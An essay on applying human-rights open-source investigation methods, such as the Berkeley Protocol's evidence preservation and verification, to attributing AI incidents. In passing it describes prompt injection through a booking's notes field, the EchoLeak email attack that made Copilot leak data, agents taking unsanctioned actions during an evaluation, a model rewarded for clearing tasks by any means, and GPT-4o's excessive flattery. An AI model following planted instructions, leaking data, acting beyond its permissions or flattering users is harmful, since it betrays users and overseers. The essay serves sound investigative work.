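# Open-source investigation by civil society as a model for attributing AI incidents

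## What open-source investigators do, and what needs explaining after an AI incident

Open-source investigation means establishing facts from information that anyone can lawfully see, buy or request, and documenting the method. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Human-rights groups and journalists use such investigations to work out who carried out killings, air strikes and digital surveillance, often when the government concerned denies involvement or keeps investigators away from the scene. AI systems now act on the open web and inside other people's software, and they sometimes cause harm. People outside the companies that build these systems may want to establish what happened, and human-rights investigators have done comparable work for more than a decade.

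Murray, McDermott and Koenig (2022), in *Mapping the Use of Open Source Research in UN Human Rights Investigations*, give examples of the three ways to obtain open-source material: browsing a public website, paying for satellite imagery, and filing a freedom-of-information request. They avoid the older term "open-source intelligence" because it ties the work to intelligence services. Di Salvo (2026), in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, reports that many journalists and civil-society groups now avoid the term too.

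### From a video to a finding

On 10 July 2018 a video began to spread online. It showed men in army fatigues leading two women and two small children down a dirt road, blindfolding them and shooting them. According to rumours, it was filmed in Mali or Cameroon, and some people thought the gunmen were members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in disguise. Two days later Cameroon's communication minister dismissed the video as "fake news", as Amnesty International's *Digitally dissecting atrocities* (2018) recounts.

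Columbia Journalism Review (2018) describes how reporters at the BBC's Africa bureau worked out where and when the killings in a video took place. A source in Cameroon thought the ridge in the background resembled one in the north of the country. The reporters compared it with Google Earth, found the match near the Nigerian border, and then matched individual trees, roads and buildings. The buildings also helped them date the killings to between November 2014 and February 2016, because one had walls in the video but none in satellite imagery from the earlier month, and another was demolished after the later one. The soldiers' shadows narrowed the range to between 20 March and 5 April 2015, since the length and direction of shadows depend on the sun's position, which changes with the season.

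The investigators still had to identify the men. The government had said that its army used neither the rifles nor the camouflage seen in the video. The reporters identified the rifles as Serbian-made Zastava M21s, which some Cameroonian troops carry, and found Facebook photographs of soldiers in the region wearing the same camouflage. Amnesty's researchers picked out names and ranks from the speech in the video. The BBC named three men who fired, and The Intercept (2018) reported that all three were on the government's list of arrested soldiers. In September 2020 a military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison and a fifth to two, after a trial that Human Rights Watch (2020) criticised for being held behind closed doors.

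None of these clues proves much alone, since anyone can steal a rifle or buy a uniform. The finding is strong because several unrelated clues agree and a reader with the same satellite images can repeat most of the steps. The investigation was not purely open-source, because the lead on the ridge came from a person and Amnesty also had testimony from the area. The government announced the arrests the month before the BBC's film came out, so they can't be credited to the film. After its release, Amnesty was still asking the government to say who had commanded the soldiers.

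### Where the practice came from, and who does it

Open-source investigators use satellite imagery, which went on commercial sale in the 2000s, and material from phones and social media. During the Arab Spring of 2011, protesters in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria posted far more video than newsrooms knew how to verify. Malachy Browne, who later co-founded the New York Times's visual investigations team, told the Reuters Institute that the Dublin company Storyful developed routines for verifying it. In 2012 Eliot Higgins, working in his spare time, began to study the serial numbers and sizes of bombs in YouTube videos of the Syrian war. Two years later he used crowdfunded money to launch the website Bellingcat, which became known for its work on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The Reuters Institute credits Bellingcat with tracing the missile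 launcher to Russia's 53rd air defence brigade. After Russian forces withdrew from the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022, leaving hundreds of civilians dead, Browne's team set out to identify the unit responsible.

Official bodies also adopted these methods, but gave them a more modest role. Murray and colleagues interviewed investigators who had worked on UN missions, and an overwhelming majority valued open sources for leads to witnesses or places worth examining. Many also said the material can be direct evidence of a violation.

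The main groups contribute different things:

- Bellingcat, now an organisation of about 40 staff based in the Netherlands, investigates and also teaches. Bellingcat publishes walkthroughs of its methods so that others can use them.
- Mnemonic preserves material. According to the Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Mnemonic* profile, it grew out of the Syrian Archive, a project of 2014 that helped Syrians keep and analyse footage of the war. It has since built archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine.
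- The Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, investigates digital espionage against civil society and examines the security of popular apps. Its subject is the closest to AI incidents, because it studies what software did and who was behind it.
- Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch combine open sources with their older craft of interviewing witnesses.
- Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, is known for reconstructing events in digital models. Crawford-Holland, Smith and Williams (2025), in *Law’s capture of human rights focused open-source investigation*, place it in a "counter-forensic" tradition, which turns the state's investigative techniques on the state.
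- University laboratories train people and write standards. By 2018 Amnesty had trained more than 100 volunteers at six universities to verify footage, and a centre at Berkeley wrote the field's best-known rulebook, the Berkeley Protocol, with the UN human rights office.

Competent groups can still disagree. After the explosion at the al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023, Human Rights Watch, Forensic Architecture and several newsrooms analysed video, satellite images and sound. Some concluded that Israel had attacked, others that a rocket fired from Gaza had gone astray. Crawford-Holland and colleagues argue that by asking what had caused the blast, everyone lost sight of the conditions that made such a mass killing possible. Whatever one thinks of the politics, they seem right about the method, which is designed to connect an act to an actor and reveals much less about why the act took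 place.

### Three questions after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an "incident" more narrowly, as an event that leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard".

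After an AI incident, investigators need to find out which system acted, who operated it, and why it acted as it did. Actor attribution covers the first two questions. The third calls for a causal explanation, which needs different evidence. The operator is the person or organisation that ran the system at the time, and the developer is the organisation that built the model. Sometimes one company is both.

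In an invented case, 400 appointments vanish one night from a veterinary clinic's online booking system. The clinic's server log lists the requests that cancelled them, each with a time, a network address and a line of text naming the software that sent it. The line names a commercial AI agent, an AI model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as web requests. The addresses belong to a range that the agent's developer publishes for its product. All the requests came through one account that a pet-insurance company had opened, and the company confirms that it was running the agent that night. The log is a trace, meaning a record outside the developer's control. Together with the insurer's confirmation, it lets an outsider identify the system that acted and its operator.

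It is still unclear why the agent did it. An employee may have told it to cancel everything, or asked it to remove duplicate bookings, and it misidentified the duplicates. A stranger may have hidden an instruction in a booking's notes field, which the agent read and followed, an attack known as prompt injection. The code that connects the model to its tools may have had a fault, or training may have rewarded the model for clearing a task list by any means that worked. Each of these would leave the same 400 lines in the clinic's log. If the clinic found a planted note, the outsider would have a likely cause but still wouldn't know whether the agent had acted on it. Finding out requires the employee's instruction and the record of the model's inputs and outputs before it acted, which the insurer and the developer hold.

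Ezell and colleagues say such an inquiry needs full activity logs (including the model's written reasoning), documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools. They apply this list to EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. A malicious email could make the assistant leak confidential data. Public advisories describe what happened, but they don't give enough information to tell whether the model mistook the email's hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

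Access to the records does not guarantee an answer either. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI itself could only say that several changes "may have played a part". A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

Investigators met the same split between "who" and "why" in 2026. On 28 February, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people according to Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties. President Trump blamed Iran. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) explains how Bellingcat reached a different view within days. Its researchers matched walls, trees and power poles in a video to satellite images, checked the shadows,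 and looked for signs of AI generation. They identified the weapon as a Tomahawk missile, which only the United States has among the countries at war. The Associated Press independently geolocated the same video, in a story carried by 1News (2026). The video shows a missile landing beside the school, not on it, so the finding about the school itself was an inference, though a good one.

Insiders gave conflicting accounts of why the strike happened. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error was probably to blame. Semafor's sources held the view in its headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, Erfan's newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review counted overreliance on AI among the causes. Using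 public images, Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the school had gained its own street entrance, that two nearby watchtowers had gone by the end of 2016, and that a football pitch had appeared by August 2017. These changes make outdated targeting data a plausible explanation, but satellite images can't show what a targeting system recommended or who relied on it.

### What incident databases do

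Several public databases collect AI incidents, but they mostly index what others have reported rather than investigate. The AI Incident Database gives each event a number and links news stories and other public reports to it. Incident 1633, for example, groups four reports under a headline that says AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI "reportedly" took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a British government evaluation. The database's *AI agent systems* page lists a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and that entry rests on Anthropic's own account. Further press stories about it would show how widely the account had spread but would not confirm it. The OECD's monitor also works from news, clustering articles and adding labels for harm, severity and place.

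The Agent Incident Registry, which the security company Enkrypt AI hosts, is stricter about sources. Each record needs a source that the curators retrieved and a sentence quoted from it word for word. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate events, merged duplicates and ended with 487 records. The registry also separates real harm from a researcher's demonstration that harm was possible. It counts EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented a customer harmed by it.

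Enkrypt AI describes its *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) as a "verified registry", but the verification covers only whether the report and the quotation exist. Kumar and colleagues write that an identifier "does not independently confirm every claim in the source", and they disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The records also lack facts that a causal explanation would need. In 390 of the 487 records, the public sources gave no outcome for any safeguard, and the field for the agent's level of tool access is blank in all 487. For an investigator, then, a database entry is a lead, much as social media posts often are for a UN mission.

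### Why outsiders might be needed

The developer usually holds most of the evidence and has an interest in the investigation's result. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation group METR lists 24 incidents drawn from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These figures suggest that detailed public knowledge of such incidents depends heavily on what developers choose to publish, and a company that published nothing would appear to have had none. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's models behave worst. Ezell and colleagues write more generally that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of their findings.

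Some developers are candid, as those 21 entries show, and a developer's engineers will often be the people best able to explain a failure. But readers can't tell what a company left out, and a customer or competitor whom the company blames can't contest the account. Cameroon's government was in a position similar to a developer's in July 2018. It could have checked which soldiers had served near that ridge, but it called the video fake. Outsiders could challenge that claim because anyone could photograph the landscape. An AI agent's actions may leave no comparable evidence, or only a few lines in a stranger's server log. In September 2026, however, investigators used public records to trace AI agents on a wiki to OpenAI.

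The question is whether the methods, rules of evidence and independence of human-rights investigators can support outside investigation of AI incidents and misuse. The answer may differ for each part of an investigation, from saving the evidence to persuading a court. Each part can reasonably be judged by what an outsider could establish if the developer refused to help. This means considering which of the three questions the method answers, with what stated certainty, and whether a sceptic who trusts neither side could check the work. The Cameroon investigation meets that standard on who fired the shots, but not on who was in command.

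## Collecting and preserving evidence

A sceptic can check an investigation only if the evidence still exists and nobody has altered it. Online material often disappears. Platforms remove violent footage that breaks their rules, people delete posts they regret, and in 2017 YouTube took down many Syrian war videos after it began using machine learning to find extremist content. Human-rights investigators therefore save material early, often before they know whether it is genuine, and record everything they do to it.

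### The Berkeley Protocol

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school published the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) after more than 150 consultations with experts. Practitioners helped shape it. Hadi al Khatib, founder of the Syrian Archive, attended a preparatory workshop in 2017, as did staff of Amnesty International and the International Criminal Court.

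The Protocol is mainly for investigators, lawyers, archivists and analysts who build cases at courts, UN commissions and human-rights groups. Judges can also use it to assess such work. It follows two older UN manuals, one on suspicious deaths and one on torture. It has no legal force, so its authority depends on whether professionals accept it as a standard. The Protocol describes a general method and leaves out specific websites and software because they change too fast. This makes the method easier to try on a new subject, such as an AI system.

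The method is a cycle of six steps:

1. In the online inquiry, investigators write down their question, separate what they know from what they assume, and search. They record the search terms and search engines that led to anything relevant. They may also monitor a website or account over time.
2. In the preliminary assessment, they decide whether to save an item. They consider whether it looks relevant and reliable, whether the file is safe to open, and what duties come with holding it. If it may soon vanish, they save the best copy they have and look for a better one later.
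3. In collection, they capture the item with a screenshot, a download or specialised software.
4. In preservation, they store it so that it stays unaltered and readable, possibly for decades.
5. In verification, they examine the source, the file and the content.
6. In the analysis, they interpret what they have, draw conclusions and look for gaps. The gaps usually send them back to the first step.

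Al Khatib still teaches almost the same cycle, as the announcement of a session in Tactical Tech's *Open Source Research Methods* (2026) shows.

### What to record, and how to keep it

Suppose an investigator finds a public web page with a video of an attack. Under the Berkeley Protocol, the minimum for use in court is the page's address, its source code and a full-page screenshot with the date and time. The source code, the text from which a browser builds the page, contains far more than the screen displays. The investigator should also save the video file, its metadata (such as the upload time or a location tag) and any comments or profile details that help to explain it. The record of the capture includes the investigator's name, the computer's IP address, any false identity the investigator used to view the page, and the time from an accurate clock.

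The last item is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, 64 of them for the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Under the Protocol's collection form, the investigator hashes every file, lists the hashes, and then hashes the list. Anyone who holds that final hash can detect a change to any part of the collection.

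A hash that only the investigator holds won't convince a determined sceptic, because the investigator could alter the file and compute a new hash. Someone else needs to have held the original hash since before the dispute began. An outside timestamping service can do this, or a lawyer who receives the hash by email on the day of capture.

A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. If someone doctors a screenshot before an investigator hashes it, the doctored version will still match the hash. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI*, which describes a prototype archive of news photographs, distinguishes between checking whether a file has changed, who signed it, and when someone secured it. Passing all three checks does not establish that what the file shows really happened.

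Chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. Investigators keep one untouched evidentiary copy and do all their work on others, preferably in a separate storage system. If they translate a document or convert a video, they record that too. The Protocol repeats IT experts' usual advice to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one copy in another place. It also recommends rechecking the hashes of random samples, since disks decay.

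### Mnemonic's archives

In a registry entry, Mnemonic (2026) reports holding over 30 million records, equal to more than 100 years of video, from Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Iran. More than 7.6 million of these records concern Ukraine, and most of those come from the messaging service Telegram, according to LawPod's *Nataliia Gladkova On The Ukrainian Archive*.

The Syrian Archive, the oldest of the collections, has published its workflow. Staff keep a list of sources they consider credible, including journalists, rescue workers and hospitals. They copy these sources' posts to the archive's own servers before checking whether a particular video is genuine. They save each video with a screenshot and a copy of the web page it appeared on, compute two different hashes, and have an outside company timestamp the files. When they convert a video to a standard format, they also keep the unconverted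 version.

By mid-2024, the Syrian Archive had reported preserving 3,578,591 videos and verifying 8,249 of them, or about one in 430. Preserving far more videos than it verifies makes sense because copying a video is quick, while verifying it can take hours of skilled work, and a video that nobody copied may be gone by the time a prosecutor wants it. Mnemonic says it contributed to French arrest warrants for Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, and three other senior officials.

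Automated bulk collection is in tension with the Berkeley Protocol's principle of data minimisation, under which investigators collect only what they can justify. The Protocol favours having people select items one by one, but accepts that bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. It seems appropriate in a war where platforms delete footage within hours.

The Syrian Archive also separates the sources who supply videos from those it consults to verify them. According to Bellingcat's *Metadata* page, Bellingcat's investigators find the material and their partner, the Yemeni Archive, preserves it. Someone who accuses Bellingcat of tampering would then have to explain the matching copy in the Yemeni Archive. AI incident databases offer nothing similar, so a person with a worrying transcript has no obvious custodian to give it to.

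### The same steps with a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks the chatbot on a preserving-jar shop's website whether she can preserve green beans by boiling the filled jars in a pan. The chatbot tells her that 40 minutes is enough. This advice is unsafe because boiling water doesn't reliably kill the spores that cause botulism. Two people end up in hospital, and the customer sends an investigator a screenshot.

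The investigator starts by listing possible explanations for the screenshot. The chatbot may have given the advice straight away, or only after the customer pressed it. It may have repeated a bad recipe from the shop's own blog. The screenshot may be fake. The investigator looks for similar complaints from other customers and archived copies of the blog.

Speed matters most in the preliminary assessment. The shop will probably fix the chatbot or switch it off as soon as it hears of the complaint, so the investigator should capture as much as possible before asking it for comment.

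The investigator now collects two kinds of material. The customer's conversation already exists, as a video would. With her permission, the investigator can film the screen while she opens the conversation and scrolls through it, and can save the account's data export if the service offers one. To find out whether the chatbot gives other people the same advice, the investigator has to prompt it for new answers, and helps to create the evidence by choosing the prompts.

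The distinction also matters under the Berkeley Protocol's definitions. The customer's private conversation is closed-source information that she volunteers. A public chatbot is harder to classify. The Protocol counts information as closed-source if it comes from communicating with other internet users, but as open-source if it comes from a website where anyone can register. A chatbot that anyone can question seems closer to a searchable website than to a person, so the investigator's own tests arguably still count as open-source work.

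A screenshot of an answer omits most of what shaped it. Besides the items that the Protocol lists for a web page, the investigator should capture:

- The model's name and version, and where that information came from. A shop may not disclose which model it uses, and the chatbot's own answer is weak evidence because models can misidentify themselves.
- The settings. These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and whether the chatbot could search the web or use other tools.
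- The system prompt, if it is visible. This is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user types anything. If the chatbot recites its instructions on request, the investigator should record that as an unconfirmed claim.
- The state of the account: whether the user had logged in, the country, the subscription, any saved preferences, and any memory of earlier chats.
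- The full conversation from the first message, with attachments, times, and any answers that the user rejected and regenerated.
- The raw data that the server returned, if the investigator can get it. It may include a request number that the developer could later match to its own logs.
- Any web page that the chatbot cited, saved at the same time.
- Repeated runs of the same prompt from fresh accounts, with every answer kept.

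The investigator then stores the files as usual, with hashes and a custody record. The analysis should claim no more than the tests support, for example that the chatbot gave the dangerous advice in 6 of 40 runs on 12 May. This result shows that the chatbot could give that advice and makes the customer's account more believable, but it doesn't prove what the chatbot told her in March or explain why it gives such advice.

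### Where the method strains

Repeated runs are necessary because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous answer once in every 20 conversations on average, and each run is independent. The chance that the answer never appears in 20 runs is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With 60 runs, it falls to about 5 percent. So an operator who tries the prompt a few times and gets only safe answers has not shown that the customer's report is false.

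An investigator who runs a prompt 1,000 times and publishes only the single bad answer tells readers very little about what customers usually see. The Berkeley Protocol is too lenient for chatbot tests. It says that investigators needn't record all their search results, since that would be a burden and prove little. This is sensible for a search engine, where the results are only a route to the evidence. But a chatbot's unremarkable answers are evidence, because without them nobody can work out how often the bad one occurs. Investigators should fix the number of runs in advance and keep a record of every run.

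The Berkeley Protocol addresses a milder version of the problem, in which a search can return different results depending on the browser, the location and the user's history. It advises investigators to run several queries on a variety of search engines and browsers. Someone testing a chatbot could adapt this by varying the wording of the prompt and the account. The Protocol also advises recording the name and version of any automated monitoring tool, along with what the investigator typed into it, and this advice applies almost unchanged to a chatbot.

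A model can also change between the incident and the test. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and the company withdrew it within days. After that, an outsider with only a few screenshots could no longer test the version that produced them. Users often see no sign of a change because the product keeps the same name and web address. If a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) are downloadable, an investigator can save and hash them, and someone else can run the identical model years later. They would still need the operator's settings and system prompt to recreate the incident.

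Transcripts are easy to alter. Every major browser has tools that let a user rewrite the text on a page before taking a screenshot. Shared links can also mislead, even when nobody intends to deceive. In many chatbots, a user can edit an earlier message and get a new answer, and a link to the conversation may then show only the final version. The person who made the link can usually delete it, so an investigator who receives one should capture the conversation immediately. The investigator should also ask to see the conversation in the original account.

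Server logs are better traces because the user doesn't control them, but they don't last. Many small websites overwrite their logs after a few weeks to save space. In the earlier example of the veterinary clinic, if investigators had called later, the log might have been gone, along with the network addresses that pointed to the agent's developer. Investigators should therefore ask a site owner to copy the logs in their first message, even before they have a theory of the case. The owner should export the original file and record who exported it, because a few lines pasted into an email are much less valuable as evidence.

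### The objection from journalists

Some journalists think that the Protocol demands too much record-keeping. In *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, Pérez de Acha (2026), a reporter who has taught open-source investigation at Berkeley, praises the document but finds it "of little use to journalists". She argues that the drafters had prosecutors in mind, whose evidence must survive cross-examination. A reporter collects what is relevant to a story and has to publish within hours, so formal chain of custody, she writes, produces "compliance theater". She would keep careful archiving but drop data minimisation, and she proposes six rules: don't hack, don't break the law, don't publish people's private details to harm them, don't exploit sources, check facts, and verify material before publishing it.

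The Protocol concedes that its requirements may be stricter than is traditional in journalism or human-rights advocacy. Pérez de Acha seems right that a reporter with a same-day deadline won't maintain an evidence vault.

Investigators of AI incidents should still take the quick preservation steps, because they can't go back and take them once the company disputes the transcript. Software can hash a folder in seconds, and noting the model version or saving the full conversation is also quick. SIRAJ, a Syrian group of investigative journalists, uses a simpler form of chain of custody for documents, in which reporters record where, when, how and from whom the source obtained each one. A reporter could do the same for a chatbot transcript in a couple of minutes.

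### Duties to the people involved

The Berkeley Protocol also sets out ethical duties. It treats accuracy as an ethical duty as well as a matter of method, so investigators should test several explanations, admit weaknesses in the data and avoid emotive language. Humility means knowing when to consult an expert and correcting errors openly. Respecting people's dignity includes publishing no more of their suffering than the finding requires.

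Publishing a full chatbot conversation can undermine the user's dignity, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs. The message that matters may come after two hours of such disclosures. Investigators need the full conversation because an earlier message may explain the chatbot's answer, but the public usually doesn't need it. A reasonable compromise is to preserve the whole conversation in restricted storage, publish the relevant part and mark the cuts. If the harmful answer contains usable instructions for a weapon, the published version should leave those out too.

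Investigators also need to protect themselves from distressing material. The drafters recommend working in pairs, avoiding graphic material late at night and warning colleagues before sharing it. Tactical Tech's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power* reports that Mnemonic's staff turn off the sound when they don't need it, or focus on a street sign instead of the violence. An investigator who runs the same abusive or suicidal exchange 60 times may need similar precautions.

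Test accounts may also require deception. An adult may have to pose as a teenager to find out how a chatbot treats teenagers. The Protocol allows false identities for security but warns that misrepresentation can damage an investigation's credibility and may be illegal in some places. Deceiving a chatbot is less serious than befriending a suspect under a false name, because a chatbot has no privacy to violate. Investigators should still disclose the invented persona in their report, for honesty and because it may have affected the chatbot's answers.

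### What an AI supplement would have to add

Most of the Protocol applies unchanged to AI incidents. Investigators can use the same hashes, clean copies, custody records and ethical principles whether a file shows an air strike or a chatbot's advice. Its gaps are in the steps before storage, where investigators need rules for identifying a model, recording its configuration, designing repeated tests and reporting how often a result occurred.

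There seems to be no revised edition that fills these gaps. The closest thing to a supplement comes from a group of lawyers and technologists who met in The Hague in July 2025. *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt* (Rewald, Simon and colleagues, 2025) outlines eight "pillars" for handling evidence that AI has generated, altered or helped to find. It explains four (auditability, corroboration, provenance and the avoidance of prejudice) and names the other four for later work. It also points out that the Protocol's approach to verification assumes a human source and a link between the digital file and a physical event.

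Their main concern is that AI can undermine evidence about something else, for example through a synthetic video of an attack. In a harmful chatbot exchange, the synthetic text is itself the event. The dispute is over whether a particular system wrote it and under what conditions, not whether a machine wrote it at all.

Two of their ideas would still help. The first is a "chain of generation", which extends chain of custody back to the model, prompts and training data behind an item. An outsider can record the prompts and often the model, but rarely the training data. The second is an "explainable-enough" standard for AI tools. Since full transparency is often impossible, investigators would keep an audit trail and make their method as reproducible as the technology allows. For a chatbot, that could mean publishing the prompts, settings and results of every run, so that others could check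 whether they get a similar proportion of bad answers.

Rewald and colleagues also discuss content credentials, signed metadata that travels with a file and records changes to it. If a chatbot's developer signed every conversation this way, the customer with the green beans could prove her transcript was genuine without the shop's help. But only the developer or the operator could add the signature, and they would have to do it before anyone had a complaint.

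## Verifying that an incident happened

Verification means checking that a piece of evidence is what people claim it is and that the event happened as they describe. It is necessary even when a file has a perfect custody record, because a genuine video may be three years old or come from another country, and a genuine transcript may leave out the instruction that led to the AI's answer.

### The standard checks

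Suppose a video of a burning market appears online with a caption that names a town and a date. An investigator would usually begin with a reverse image search for earlier copies of its frames. If a copy appears in a news story published before that date, the caption is false. If the search finds no copy, the caption could still be false, because search engines index only part of the web.

The investigator then finds the place by geolocation, which means matching hills, buildings and roads in the picture to satellite images or street photographs, as the BBC's reporters did with the ridge in Cameroon. To find the date, the investigator can compare the sky with weather records, look for shopfronts that have since changed, and measure shadows. For example, if a 3-metre signpost at 50 degrees north casts a 3-metre shadow pointing due north, the sun must be due south, 45 degrees above the horizon.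 At that latitude the midday sun reaches 40 degrees at the equinoxes and about 63 degrees in late June, so it passes 45 degrees only around 3 April and 10 September. The investigator could use the leaves on the trees to tell which date is right.

Investigators can corroborate a video of a fire with other people's footage, statements from hospital staff, or a later satellite image of the burnt roof. These sources have to be independent of each other, so twenty accounts that repost one clip count as one source.

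Each of these checks compares the claim with evidence that the person making it did not control, such as the shape of the hills, the sun's path or a stranger's video. A false claim is therefore likely to contradict some of that evidence.

### What generated images and video change

The checks assume that a camera recorded the scene, so they work best against a real recording with a false caption, which used to be the usual kind of fake. A forger can now have a model turn a real photograph into a video, or use an editing tool to add a body to a picture of a street. The fake keeps the real buildings and shadows, so matching them to a satellite image shows only where the original photograph was taken.

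Small edits can matter as much as invented scenes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph that someone submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone. An edit had removed two parked vehicles and left most of the scene unchanged.

Three staff members of WITNESS, a group that helps people document abuses on video, argue in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* that geolocation can show that an event plausibly happened in a place, but not that the footage of it is genuine. When they wrote, Veo 3 and Sora 2 were the new video generators, and they thought that models still struggled to reproduce a real place well enough to pass a careful geolocation. They expected that limit to disappear, but their main point holds whether or not it does.

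### How well machines and people spot fakes

Yu and colleagues tested detection software on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated publicly and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers confirmed each fake from outside evidence, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The test covered ten purpose-built visual detectors, six language models specialised in image forensics, and eight general-purpose models such as Gemini and GPT.

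All ten visual detectors did worse on this test set than on older ones. PE-518, for example, averaged 95 percent across eight earlier benchmarks but scored about 61 percent here, where guessing would score 50. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model, performed best, catching 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6 percent of the genuine photographs. For 37 percent of the fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors classified them as real, so running several detectors helps less than one might hope.

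The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how common fakes are, as well as on its error rates. If 100 of the 1,000 images that reach an investigator are fake, a detector with Gemini's error rates would flag 60 of the fakes and 14 genuine images, so about four in five of its flags would be right. It would miss the other 40 fakes. The average visual detector would flag 28 fakes and 104 genuine images, so about one in five of its flags would be right.

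Even these results may be too favourable. The benchmark contains only fakes that somebody had already exposed, and a general-purpose model may recognise a well-known fabrication instead of detecting it. Sometimes, though, a model's knowledge of events helps legitimately, because checking a picture against outside facts is a long-established way to verify it. The model Kimi flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it knew the sign had survived that fire, while GPT accepted the same image because the lighting looked right.

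Video is harder to verify. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and had nine generators continue the first frame of each, producing 16,056 fakes that begin with a real scene. A detector's score was how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Seven traditional detectors had scored between 68 and 99 percent on public test sets, but on the crisis clips their average score ranged from 44 to 57 percent depending on the generator, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When Liang and colleagues simulated the degradation that sharing causes, the proportion of fakes caught by five specially trained set-ups fell from 46 percent to 1.4 percent.

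People do little better by eye. Reviewers in the same study recognised 69 percent of the fakes from open-source generators, 53 percent of those from closed commercial ones and 41 percent of those from Seedance 2.0. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) had 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists label 22 clips. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) showed 18 real and 18 generated clips to 87 untrained viewers, who scored 79 percent on animated photographs and 43 percent on videos generated from text alone.

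| Who or what judged | Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors, average (Yu and colleagues) | Images | 28% | 12% |
| Six forensic language models, average (Yu and colleagues) | Images | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose models, average (Yu and colleagues) | Images | 52% | 6% |
| 225 students and specialists (*Reality Perception Gap*) | Video | 45% | 33% |
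| 87 untrained viewers (Sarfraz and colleagues) | Video | 57% | 36% |

The rows come from different material, so they can't be used to rank people against machines. They are also weak evidence about professional investigators, because only 13 of the 225 people in *Reality Perception Gap* were specialists, and the participants judged clips by watching them, without maps, weather records or a source to call. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept anyone's judgment that a clip "looks real" or "looks generated" as a finding.

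### Real footage that people call fake

The last column of the table shows that people in both groups rejected about a third of the genuine clips. Cameroon's minister called a real video fake in 2018, and AI now gives an official who does the same a more believable excuse. This advantage to liars is called the "liar's dividend".

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can run it through one detector after another and publish the result that suits them. If the ten visual detectors in Yu and colleagues' test made their mistakes independently, about 72 percent of genuine photographs would be flagged by at least one of them. Their mistakes probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but a determined critic would still often find one that flags the photograph.

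Honest experts also disagree about whether footage is genuine. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video, apparently filmed from a CCTV screen, of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajirish. Fact-checkers matched the buildings, compared the clip with other footage and declared it genuine. Detection specialists whom WITNESS consulted noticed blurred patches and thought the blast moved the motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. The disagreement about the video remains unresolved, though nobody denies the strike, which is well documented by other evidence. The two groups were partly answering different questions, because the fact-checkers had good evidence that the event happened and the specialists' doubts were about the file.

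WITNESS's staff want investigators to keep those questions separate. They worry most about a manipulated clip that is the only source for a claim, or that adds a new claim to a real event. They cite Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison as fabricated footage that major newsrooms had validated. They recommend documenting carefully, using several independent sources, and putting people who know the local language and politics in charge. Such people can notice an implausible uniform or phrase that a remote analyst would miss.

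Investigators already do some of this routinely, as in Bellingcat's work on the missile video from Minab. Newsrooms have also had to become more careful about claiming certainty. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can't trust our eyes* describes how newsrooms amended their first reports on the al-Ahli hospital explosion and added editors' notes, even though that case involved no dispute about AI-generated video.

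### Reports of AI incidents

A report that a chatbot or an agent did something harmful usually lacks the physical details, such as hills and shadows, that help investigators work out where and when a photo was taken. Often the person making the claim also supplies all the evidence, such as a screenshot, and only the operator or the developer could confirm it. An investigator therefore has to look for the little evidence that the claimant did not control. This might be a third party's server log (although software can give a false name when it visits a website), a backup with a timestamp, or an admission by a company that had reason to deny the incident.

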